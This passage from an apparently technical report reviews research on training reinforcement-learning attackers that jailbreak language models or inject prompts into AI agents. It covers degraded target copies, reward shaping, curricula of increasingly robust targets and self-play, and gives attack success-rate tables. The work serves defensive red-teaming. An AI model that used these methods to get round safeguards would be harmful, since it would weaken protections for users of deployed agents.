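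That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a well-defended original gives safe answers to nearly everything. Suppose that 10 attacks out of 1,000 defeat the original, 300 defeat the copy, and the two sets are unrelated. The copy then resists 700 attacks, about seven of which defeat the original. The original is therefore safe in 99% of the cases where the copy is safe, yet the attacker gets no reward for about seven of the ten attacks that the developer wants to find. A better measure would be the share of successful attacks on the original that also defeat the copy, but a developer facing a cold start has few or no such attacks to measure it with.

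### How far to weaken the copy

A copy that is too similar to the original gives the attacker hardly any extra reward, and one that is too damaged rewards attacks unrelated to the original. Liu and colleagues devised a measure called the First Inverse Rate to choose from their series of copies.

To calculate the First Inverse Rate, they number the original model 0 and the copies 1, 2, 3 and so on, from least to most degraded. They send the same attack prompt to all of them and record a 1 for a harmful answer and a 0 for a safe one. If each copy is strictly weaker than the one before, the record is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A record of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 breaks this order, because copy 2 gave a harmful answer and copies 3 and 4 did not. Copy 2 is then the first inverse for that prompt, meaning the first model in the series to give a harmful answer where a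 more degraded one gives a safe one. A copy's First Inverse Rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse.

Liu and colleagues plot this rate for each copy in the series and use the last copy before it rises sharply. They think the rise happens because too much harmful data starts to make the answers inconsistent, so the chosen copy is about as weak as it can be while still behaving predictably.

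They tested the rule by training attackers with each of six copies for six targets. The copy the rule selected produced the best attacks on the original, even though the more degraded copies were easier to attack. So a high success rate against a copy is a poor guide to how useful that copy is, much as high win rates at low search budgets were in Go.

The rule is easy to apply because it requires only the models' answers to a set of prompts, while comparing the copies directly would require training an attacker for each. It has two drawbacks. First, a copy can count as an inverse only if a more degraded copy resists, so the developer has to make some copies that are too weak to find the right one. Second, the rate is a poor measure of nesting with the original. If an attack defeats the original and any of the copies resists it, the first inverse is the original, so the rates for the copies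 come entirely from prompts that the original resists. A developer can use these rates during a cold start to check whether the copies weaken in an orderly way, but not whether a copy shares the original's flaws.

### What the degraded copy added

Liu and colleagues also trained attackers with the degraded copy but without early termination, which shows what the copy contributes. The table shows attack success rates against the original models, in per cent, starting with the targets on which the copy helped most. "Examples only" is an untrained attacker with four sample strategies in its prompt.

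| Target | Examples only | Plain reinforcement learning | With degraded copy | With copy and early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.6 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 48.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.8 | 17.8 | 35.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 27.2 | 17.5 | 32.6 | 51.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 18.8 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30.9 | 20.4 | 30.8 | 42.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.6 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 56.4 |
| Yi 6B | 36.0 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 52.5 |
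| Llama 2 7B | 6.8 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 23.8 | 32.6 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Yi 9B | 28.1 | 39.8 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5 | 44.2 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| R2D2 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.4 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 44.9 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Average | 21.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 38.4 |

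The copy alone raised the average success rate from 21.8% to 29.2%. It roughly doubled success on Vicuna 13B and quadrupled it on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 2 7B, where plain reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from, success rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The copy made almost no difference on four targets, including Llama 3 8B (14.55% to 14.60%) and R2D2, a model trained against automated attacks (8.6% to 9.8%). Liu and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't estimate the variation between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

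A shortage of reward can't fully explain this pattern. If it did, the copy should have helped most where plain reinforcement learning did worst, but it helped far more on Vicuna 13B, which started at 17.8%, than on R2D2, which started at 8.6%. On Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, early termination made little difference either, and every trained attacker finished within 1.5 percentage points of the others. Something other than the reward probably limited those attackers. It may have been the format, since a general instruction for rewording requests has a limited effect against some models, but the experiment did not test this.

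The comparison also somewhat overstates the copy's benefit, because plain reinforcement learning was a weak baseline. On average it was barely better than the untrained attacker with four examples, and on nine of the 16 targets it was worse. The attacker trained with the degraded copy beat the untrained one on 13 targets, so the copy did more than repair a poor training run. The clearest exception is R2D2, where the untrained attacker succeeded 27.2% of the time, more than twice the rate of the full method.

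Early termination alone added 2.9 points on average and the copy alone added 7.4, but together they added 16.6, plausibly because each makes up for a weakness of the other. The copy supplies frequent rewards, and early termination lets the attacker earn them only with attacks that are new and still ask for the original harmful thing.

The results for diversity fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning an attacker's strategies were. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, using the degraded copy alone made the strategies more alike on 11 of the 16 targets and more varied on only three. Early termination alone made them more varied on 13. Liu and colleagues conclude that both components improve diversity, but their figures support this only for early termination. A degraded copy raises the attacker's success rate, but it could therefore give a developer who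 wants attacks as training data a narrower range of them.

They also defended each target against the strategies found in the first round and then attacked it again. The average success rate in this second round was 16.0% for plain reinforcement learning, 38.3% with the degraded copy, 38.3% with early termination but no copy, and 38.2% with both. Liu and colleagues describe the copy as crucial to the improvement, but early termination alone improved the success rate just as much, so the second round gives no particular reason to prefer a weakened target.

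### Larger targets weakened through their prompts

Liu and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as if the models' weights were unavailable, and weakened the models with examples in the prompt. The full method had a success rate of 14.88% on the Llama model and 14.47% on the Qwen model, compared with 4.99% and 4.53% for plain reinforcement learning and 5.49% and 3.53% for the untrained attacker.

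An advantage of weakening a model through its prompt is that its weights stay exactly the same, as they did in the Go experiments when KataGo was given a smaller search budget, so any flaws in the weights are present in both versions. The prompt can still create artefacts of its own, for instance if the model imitates the format of the examples. Liu and colleagues did not run the prompt-weakened copy without early termination on these two models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the copy. On the smaller models, the copy accounted for anywhere from none to most of the gain.

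### Why a useful hint can change which attack is best

The reward for defeating the copy is a form of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards a goal it rarely reaches by chance. The learner may pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching its destination. If the trainer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than it would by arriving. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode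 in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The trainer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s* that the learner can be in. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner scales down rewards for each step of delay. The learner gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. In the bicycle example, let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the destination, and let γ be 1. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the trainer added anything.

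The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards over a whole attempt. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel after discounting. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. This total depends only on where the learner started, so whatever behaviour was best without the extra rewards is still best with them.

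An attack in Auto-RT takes one step. The starting state is the attacker's task, the action is the attack it writes, and the attempt then ends. With a final potential of zero, the extra reward for any attack *a* is

γ × 0 − Φ(*s*) = −Φ(*s*)

The attack does not appear on the right-hand side, so this kind of shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every attack the learner could write. It can't make a promising attack score higher than a hopeless one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant, so a group in which every attack fails still provides no training signal.

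Splitting the attack into more steps doesn't change this. A trainer could treat the copy's answer as an intermediate state and give it a high potential if it is harmful. The attacker would then earn a bonus when the copy fails, but it would lose the same amount, apart from discounting, when the attempt ends. The same holds if each word the attacker writes counts as a step. In longer tasks, such as an attack over several exchanges, potentials can still help by showing which step made progress, but they cannot make one complete attack worth more than another.

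The reward in Auto-RT is higher when an attack defeats the copy, whether or not it defeats the original, and it has to be in order to be useful. Let *r*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* defeats the original and *h*(*a*) the chance that it defeats the copy. The attacker maximises *r*(*a*) + *h*(*a*), so it prefers an attack that is worse against the original whenever that attack's lead against the copy is larger than the other attack's lead against the original. During a cold start all the values of *r* are close to zero, so even a small difference in *h* can decide which attack it prefers, as in the earlier example of strategies A and B.

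Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward without the potential-based form may make a worse policy the best one unless the trainer can assume something more about the task. Auto-RT could therefore still work under the right assumption, and it would be enough for the copy and the original to rank all attacks in the same order. Nested failures are a weaker condition and are enough only if some attack defeats the original every time. That attack then also defeats the copy every time and earns the maximum average reward of 2, which no less reliable attack can match. The summed reward can favor a worse attack when even the best attack on the original usually fails, as it did with most of the models that Liu and colleagues attacked.

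Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on such a learner as raising its initial estimates by the potential of each state. In a one-step attack, every initial estimate rises by the same amount. This can encourage exploration, because each failed attack then looks worse than the untried ones, but it doesn't help the learner choose among them.

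The result suggests a reason to train the attacker against the copy first and then switch to the original, instead of adding the rewards from both. After the switch, the attacker is trained only to succeed against the original, and the copy affects only where that training starts.

### Jailbreak-R1: three copies, weakest first

In Jailbreak-R1, Guo and colleagues cite Auto-RT but use the degraded copies one after another instead of adding their rewards to the original model's. They say this keeps the reward stable and uses fewer resources. The same reasoning applies to a sequence of different models, where, according to Yin and colleagues, an attacker trained at one stage may already succeed occasionally at the next.

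The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, trained in three stages. In the first, it learns from 2,000 example attacks, each with an explanation of its reasoning. (Guo and colleagues call this stage the cold start, but elsewhere in this report the term usually means the state this stage is meant to avoid.) In the second, the attacker practises without a target and is rewarded for attacks that keep to the assigned goal and differ from the other attempts in the same group. The third stage adds a target.

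To make the copies, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and saved it after one, two and three passes through the data (epochs). The attacker trained first on the three-epoch copy, which was the weakest, then on the two-epoch and one-epoch copies, with a third of about 5,000 attack goals for each. The curriculum never included the original model, but the one-epoch copy may have been close to it, because one pass through 100 examples amounts to only about 13 updates at the batch size they give.

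An attack that fails earns 0 in this stage, and one that succeeds earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 for being different from the other attempts in its group. When the copy is so weak that every attack in a group succeeds, the bonuses still differ, so the attacker keeps learning to vary its attacks. The bonus doesn't help when every attack in a group fails, because they all earn 0.

Guo and colleagues tested the finished attacker on HarmBench against eight models that are now old. They also tested a variant trained the same way but without the 2,000 examples. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of both attackers and of the best of seven earlier methods on each model.

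| Target | Jailbreak-R1 | Without the example stage | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 89.5 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.5 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 |

Jailbreak-R1 outperformed every earlier method on all eight models, by 1 to 21.5 points. These figures are not comparable with Auto-RT's much lower ones, such as 13.5% on Llama 2 7B. Jailbreak-R1 writes a separate attack for each request, while Auto-RT needs strategies that work across requests, and the two projects used different classifiers to decide what counted as harmful.

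Guo and colleagues cannot have fine-tuned the four commercial models, which they could access only through an interface, so the attacks worked on models other than the training target. The paper does not name the model behind the three copies. An example command in their released code fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that is not among the eight in the table. If they used it for the published results too, the attacker had never trained against any version of those eight models, and the copies were closer to a general practice target than to weakened versions of a particular safeguard.

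It is hard to tell how much the copies contributed. The variant in the third column also trained against them, so the difference between the two Jailbreak-R1 columns reflects the value of the 2,000 examples. To test the copies, Guo and colleagues trained the attacker from the end of the second stage against the undegraded model instead. They report that the reward rose steadily only for the attacker trained against the copies.

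This shows that the copies gave the attacker something to learn from, as intended, but not that what it learned was useful against the original model. The two reward curves come from different targets, and a degraded model is easier to attack, so the curve for the copies would have risen even if the attacker had learned only artefacts of the weakened copies. Guo and colleagues do not report both attackers' success rates against the same undegraded model, which would settle the question. Auto-RT's results are uneven but more informative on this point, because every score is for attacks on the original model.

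After the curriculum, Guo and colleagues briefly trained the attacker further against particular targets. Training against Llama 2 7B raised success against that model by 3.8% and also helped against Qwen 2.5 7B and Vicuna 7B, but success against Llama 3 8B fell by 4.3%. Training against Qwen 2.5 7B slightly raised success against that model, while success against others rose or fell slightly. Guo and colleagues conclude that vulnerabilities differ partly from model to model. The changes are small enough that some may be noise, but the loss on Llama 3 after training against Llama 2 suggests that an older model from the same developer may not be a good practice target for a newer one.

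## Sequences of increasingly robust targets

A developer can train the attacker against other models that are easier to defeat, instead of making a weaker copy of the target. Researchers have tried this mainly with prompt injection, where the attack is text hidden in something an AI agent reads. The attacker can train against an easy model and a hard one at the same time, or against a series of models one after another. Both approaches have produced attackers that defeat well-defended models, but the results depend heavily on which easy model the attacker starts with.

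### An easy and a defended model together

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained on both at once, using a method called RL-Hammer. The attacker, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, rewrites a hostile task as text that the experimenters place in the output of one of the agent's tools. They used the InjecAgent benchmark, where the agent has only two tools, the one its user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use.

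Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the same model further trained to ignore injected instructions. Training on an easier model first did not solve the problem. An attacker trained on a small Llama model earned almost no reward from GPT-4o, even when Wen and colleagues continued its training on GPT-4o.

They noticed, however, that midway through training on the easy model the attacker occasionally wrote attacks that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. They attribute the failed switch to the attacker later overfitting to the easy model. In the example of strategies A and B, the useful strategy may likewise become too rare before the developer switches targets. Joint training can reinforce a transferable attack as soon as it appears.

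The reward in RL-Hammer is 1 if an attack defeats both models, α if it defeats only the robust one, 1 − α if it defeats only the easy one, and 0 if it defeats neither. With *r*(*a*) and *h*(*a*) as the chances that attack *a* defeats the robust model and the easy one, the average reward is

α*r*(*a*) + (1 − α)*h*(*a*)

When α is one half, the reward is the fraction of targets defeated, which under GRPO has the same effect as the plain sum of the two rewards. Unlike the reward in Auto-RT, it is still positive when an attack defeats only the robust model, so it does not depend on nested failures. It can favour the wrong strategy, as a plain sum can. In the earlier example, strategy B gets a higher reward than strategy A only if α is above about 0.89.

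Joint training can shift the attacker to the harder target without a scheduled switch. Once nearly every attack defeats the easy model, that part of the reward is the same for every attempt in a group, and GRPO subtracts it. The remaining differences in reward come only from the robust model, so the attacker learns to defeat that one. But if the attacker masters the easy model before it has ever defeated the robust one, all the rewards are equal and training stalls again.

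When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker directly on the robust model on InjecAgent, its reward stayed close to zero. When they added an easy model to the training, the reward rose first on the easy model and then on the robust one. In testing, an attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B never defeated GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded in 98% of test cases.

The setting probably helped. The untrained attacker already defeated Llama 3.1 8B in 25% of cases, so there was plenty of reward at the start, and an agent with two tools needs to make only one wrong decision for the attack to succeed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with many tools and longer tasks, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that drop is due to the agents' limited ability. Even when the hostile task came as an ordinary user request, GPT-4o completed it in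 only 63% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40%.

### Which attacks carried over between models

Wen and colleagues also tested each attacker against models it had not trained on. The table shows some of their InjecAgent results, as percentage success rates over 100 test cases. Every attacker had Llama 3.1 8B as its easy target.

| Robust model in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
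|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98 | 98 | 99 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 14 | 70 | 98 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 26 | 30 | 5 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 100 | 40 | 63 | 63 | 29 | 72 |

The top row shows that an attacker can score high on an easy model and still do poorly against most others. The attacker defeated Llama 3.1 8B every time, but did well against only one other model in the table, Meta-SecAlign-8B, where 43% of its attacks succeeded even though it had not trained on that model. Meta-SecAlign-8B is the same Llama model with defensive training added, so this pair is the closest in the table to a safeguard and its weakened version.

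Attacks did not always transfer between models from the same developer. Attacks trained on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model worked almost perfectly on the larger one, but those trained on GPT-5-mini never worked on GPT-5. Attacks could also transfer between models from different developers, since the GPT-4o attacker defeated Meta-SecAlign-70B in 70% of cases.

The bottom row is also a counterexample to nested failures. That attacker trained on both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, yet it succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5 and only 29% against GPT-5-mini, so many of its attacks must defeat the larger model but not the smaller one. A developer who first tested the attacks on GPT-5-mini and discarded those that failed would have lost most of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.

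Wen and colleagues also compared RL-Hammer with Jailbreak-R1, the attacker that Guo and colleagues trained on three degraded copies. The comparison used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the target. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 47% of requests within ten attempts, and RL-Hammer on 99%. If RL-Hammer trained on GPT-4o here, as it did in the main experiment, much of the difference may be because Jailbreak-R1 never practiced on the real target.

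RL-Hammer's attacks had high success rates but little variety. A language model that compared pairs of them judged that both used the same strategy 96% of the time. Separate training runs sometimes settled on different strategies, so a developer could get some variety by training several attackers. Rewarding variety directly worked badly because the attacker learned to change superficial features of the text while keeping the same underlying attack.

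Adding an easy second target is not always the best remedy for scarce rewards. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) reran RL-Hammer against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 benchmarks in which a model answers questions about documents or otherwise processes them. RL-Hammer succeeded in 48% of single attempts on average, compared with 5% for plain GRPO. Their own algorithm, which trains on the defended model alone, reached 87%. They suggest that the undefended and defended models may have pushed the attacker's training in different directions, but they did not test this.

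The *PISmith* paper also says that developers can order mathematics problems from easy to hard but cannot easily adjust how hard a target is to attack. Six months later, three of the paper's four authors and two new collaborators adjusted this difficulty by changing the target.

### One attacker and a sequence of targets

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. Each stage started with the attacker from the previous stage. The training tasks, the attacker's instructions and the learning algorithm (PISmith) stayed the same, so only the target changed between stages.

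The tasks come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases covering GitHub, daily life and shopping. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on the 180 GitHub cases and tested it on all 560. The final targets were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives ASR@10, the percentage of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Training targets | Success on Luna | Success on Terra |
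|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and final target together (RL-Hammer) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The choice of first target and the addition of an intermediate target accounted for nearly all the improvement. Starting with GPT-5-nano instead of GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate against Luna from 1.4% to 87.5%. Putting Luna between GPT-5-nano and Terra raised the success rate against Terra from 1.6% to 45.0%. The failed sequences also went from weak to robust targets, so that order alone is not enough.

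The overall figures include the GitHub cases that the attacker had trained on, but excluding them changes the results only slightly. On the daily-life and shopping cases combined, the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and then Luna succeeded about 85% of the time against Luna, and the attacker that went through all three stages succeeded about 39% of the time against Terra.

Training on Terra also improved the attacker's results against Luna, from 87.5% to 93.8%. But in Go, the cyclic-adversary became worse at beating an early KataGo network as it got better at beating a later one. Luna and Terra are probably more alike than those two networks.

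The comparison between a sequence and joint training is less clear than it appears in the table. For the RL-Hammer runs, the easy model was Llama 3.1 8B, and no run combined GPT-5-nano and Luna in joint training. Since the sequence that began with GPT-4o-mini also failed, the choice of easy model may matter more than whether the attacker trains on the two models together or in turn. One practical advantage of a sequence is that the developer pays for queries to the expensive final model only once the attacker has some chance against it.

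### The pre-stage test

Yin and colleagues choose the next target by freezing the attacker (they stop updating it) and measuring its success against candidate targets on the training tasks. They try the final target first and use it if the attacker succeeds at all. If the attacker always fails, they use the most robust of the other candidates that it can sometimes defeat. If it cannot defeat any of them, the procedure stops and reports failure.

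This can stand in for an estimate of how many groups of attempts would be informative, and it takes only ten attempts per training case, far fewer than a full stage of training. Yin and colleagues report it for both sequences that ended with Terra. As mentioned earlier, the attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts. The attacker that had trained on GPT-5-nano and then Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, and at least once in 6.1% of cases.

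Those percentages correspond to about 34 successes, all in 11 of the 180 cases. About three in ten attempts on those 11 cases succeeded, and none did on the other 169. If the successes had been spread evenly over all the cases, about 14% of groups of eight attempts would have been informative. Because they were concentrated, the share is closer to 6%. That was enough for the attacker to improve from 6.1% to 58.3% on the GitHub cases, including cases where it had never succeeded before.

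The test is less decisive in the other direction. After its stage against Terra, the attacker that had started with no successes reached 1.2% of attempts and 2.2% of cases on GitHub. By the researchers' criterion, it was then ready for another stage against the same target. Its success rate per attempt was not far below the 1.9% from which the other attacker's success rate had climbed, though its successes were confined to about four cases. The successful sequence also included one more stage of training. Yin and colleagues report no run that gave the same extra training to the attacker without the Luna stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Luna itself.

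It is also unclear how far above zero the attacker's success rate needs to be at the start of a stage. One success in 1,800 attempts would pass the test, but training might take a very long time to build on it. The only reported starting success rates for a stage against Terra are zero and 1.9%. The useful threshold could lie anywhere between them, or it could depend mostly on how many different cases the attacker can win. Yin and colleagues give no corresponding measurements for the Luna stage, where the choice between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano made a large difference.

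A developer could also apply the test more often. Yin and colleagues run it at the end of each stage, but RL-Hammer's transferable attacks appeared in the middle of training on the easy model. Neither paper tried saving snapshots of the attacker during a stage and testing several of them against the next target, which might find one that passes when the final snapshot fails.

### Why GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target

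GPT-4o-mini did provide enough reward for the attacker to learn. The attacker reached a high success rate against GPT-4o-mini, but almost nothing it had learned was useful against Luna.

Yin and colleagues compared the attacks that four of their attackers wrote for the same test case. The one trained on GPT-4o-mini openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic that developers train newer models to resist. The attackers trained on GPT-5-nano and later models had dropped this tactic for a less confrontational approach, which each further stage refined. In terms of the earlier example, strategy A worked against GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5-nano was robust enough to make A ineffective but still weak enough for the attacker to find a better strategy. This explanation fits the success rates well, but one test case cannot establish that it accounts for the whole difference.

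It also suggests that a target can be too weak even when it gives a steady reward. The formula for informative groups would rate GPT-4o-mini as a good training target as long as the attacker sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The formula does not measure whether the successful attacks will also work on the next model, so this has to be tested on that model.

### Models the attacker had never faced

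Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker whose training had ended with Terra on six other models, without training it further. The table gives ASR@10 in per cent.

| Target | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4 | 97.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 80.0 | 97.5 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
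| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9 | 20.5 | 2.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.8 |

Before any training, the attacker scored zero against five of these models and 0.2% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. The curriculum therefore taught it something not specific to OpenAI's models. How well this carried over to new kinds of task depended on the target. The attacker succeeded equally often against GPT-6-Luna and SecOPD on the GitHub cases, but much less often against GPT-6-Luna on the shopping cases, so testing in one domain could give a badly wrong estimate of the risk in another.

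The benchmark's own fixed attack failed every time against the first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth models in the table, and succeeded in 3.6% of cases against SecOPD. These low success rates are poor evidence of robustness, because *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that its built-in attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

SecOPD is the most interesting of the six targets because its developers had tested it with a trained attacker. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to text containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same text without one. They then used PISmith to train an attacker directly against the fine-tuned model. This attacker succeeded within ten attempts on only 9.0% of test examples, compared with 94.0% for an attacker trained against the best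 earlier defence of this type. The curriculum-trained attacker, which had never trained on SecOPD, reached 87.1%.

The two figures come from different benchmarks and are not directly comparable. Peng and colleagues measured whether the model's written answer followed the injected instruction, and they had trained the model on similar text tasks. AgentDyn measures whether an agent takes a harmful action with its tools, which the defensive training did not cover. SecOPD may be weaker on agent tasks. The directly trained attacker may also have received too little reward to learn well, in which case 9.0% understates SecOPD's vulnerability on text tasks too. Running the curriculum attacker on the text benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

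The attackers were also effective on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which they had not trained on. The attacker from the Luna stage succeeded within ten attempts in 72.5% of cases against Luna, and the one from the Terra stage in 29.9% of cases against Terra. Success rates against Terra ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks. AgentDyn is built on AgentDojo, so these results are weaker evidence of generality than results on an unrelated benchmark would be.

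### Reusing a trained attacker

An attacker trained through one curriculum can be trained further against the next target. Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker on Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only the GitHub cases, and its overall success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same training raised its success rate from 22.0% to 73.9% against Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that the attacker had never trained on and that Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection.

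That result is more encouraging than the one from Jailbreak-R1, where extra training on Llama 2 made the attacker slightly worse against Llama 3. Consecutive releases of a model may share far more flaws than different generations do. This suggests that developers could use the previous release as a practice target for the next one, if the pre-stage test confirms some transfer.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, was too expensive for Yin and colleagues to train against. The Terra attacker succeeded against Sol within ten attempts in 7.3% of all cases and 16.7% of the GitHub cases. The GitHub rate is well above the 6.1% at which the stage against Terra started, so a stage against Sol would probably provide some reward to learn from, though it is unknown how high the success rate would go.

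### Robustness or family resemblance

The easier targets in these sequences are different models, not weakened copies of the final one. GPT-5-nano is more robust than GPT-4o-mini, but it also belongs to a later generation, closer to GPT-5.6. Either difference could explain why it was the better first target. The same problem affects the step from GPT-5-nano to Luna. Wallace and colleagues used successive automated attackers in training every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2, so the GPT-5.6 models may differ from GPT-5-nano in which attacks they learned to resist as well as how strongly.

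The distinction matters when a developer chooses a practice target. A moderately robust model from any company might do if the level of robustness is the main factor, but if the target has to resemble the real safeguard, a lightly weakened copy would be a natural choice. RL-Hammer's results give some support to each view. The attacks transferred from Llama 3.1 8B to its own defended version better than to any other robust model in the table, but attacks on GPT-4o worked well on a Meta model and hardly at all on GPT-5. Separating the two effects would require targets made from the same model with different levels of robustness, as well as targets from different families with the same level.

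An attacker that sometimes succeeds before a stage begins can learn from that stage, but it may not go on to find most of the target's weaknesses. The curriculum trains a single attacker through successive stages, and each stage reinforces the attacks that already work on its target. The Terra stage began with successes in 11 cases. If those all came from one kind of attack, training may have made that kind more reliable without the attacker discovering any other.

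Yin and colleagues measure how often attacks succeed, but not how many kinds of attack there are. In their comparison of attacks on one test case, the later attackers refine a shared approach, which may also explain why the attacks transferred to so many models. If so, training a model to resist that approach might sharply lower the attacker's score while leaving other weaknesses in place. The 45.0% success rate against Terra is therefore evidence of a serious vulnerability, but a low score from the same attacker would not be good evidence of safety. A developer could test more broadly by starting several attackers on different first targets and comparing what they find, though this would mean running the whole sequence several times.

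## Defenders that grow stronger while the attacker trains

Building a sequence of targets by hand means finding a suitable model for each stage, and one bad choice can waste the whole run. Self-play, in which the attacker and defender train at the same time, removes the need to choose. At the start the defender resists few attacks, so the attacker can learn from the ones that succeed. The defender then learns to resist those attacks, and the attacker has to find others. The early defender is in effect a weakened version of the later one, and it improves in much smaller steps than those between released models.

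This method requires training the defender, which most outside testers can't do. In self-play, the defender may also improve so fast that the attacker stops winning, and the defender at the end of the run may differ from the safeguard the developer deploys.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

Game researchers had already dealt with attackers that stop winning. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league of human players in 2019. DeepMind trained AlphaStar's main agents alongside exploiters, which practised finding their weaknesses.

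A new exploiter could lose almost every game against a current main agent, so when its chance of winning was below 20%, it played half of its games against past versions of the main agents. The training system chose among these versions with a weight of *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the exploiter's chance of beating that version. The weight is highest for an even match and zero for an opponent that the exploiter always or never beats. The chance of an informative group follows the same pattern. For groups of two attempts it is 2*s*(1 − *s*), so the exploiter met each past version in proportion to how often two games against it would give one win and one loss.

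When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system saved a copy for other agents to practise against. It then reset the exploiter to weights learned by imitating human players. The main agents played half of their games against past opponents, because an agent that plays only its latest rival can cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat old ones. A safeguard could likewise become vulnerable to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones.

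### How GPT-Red trains

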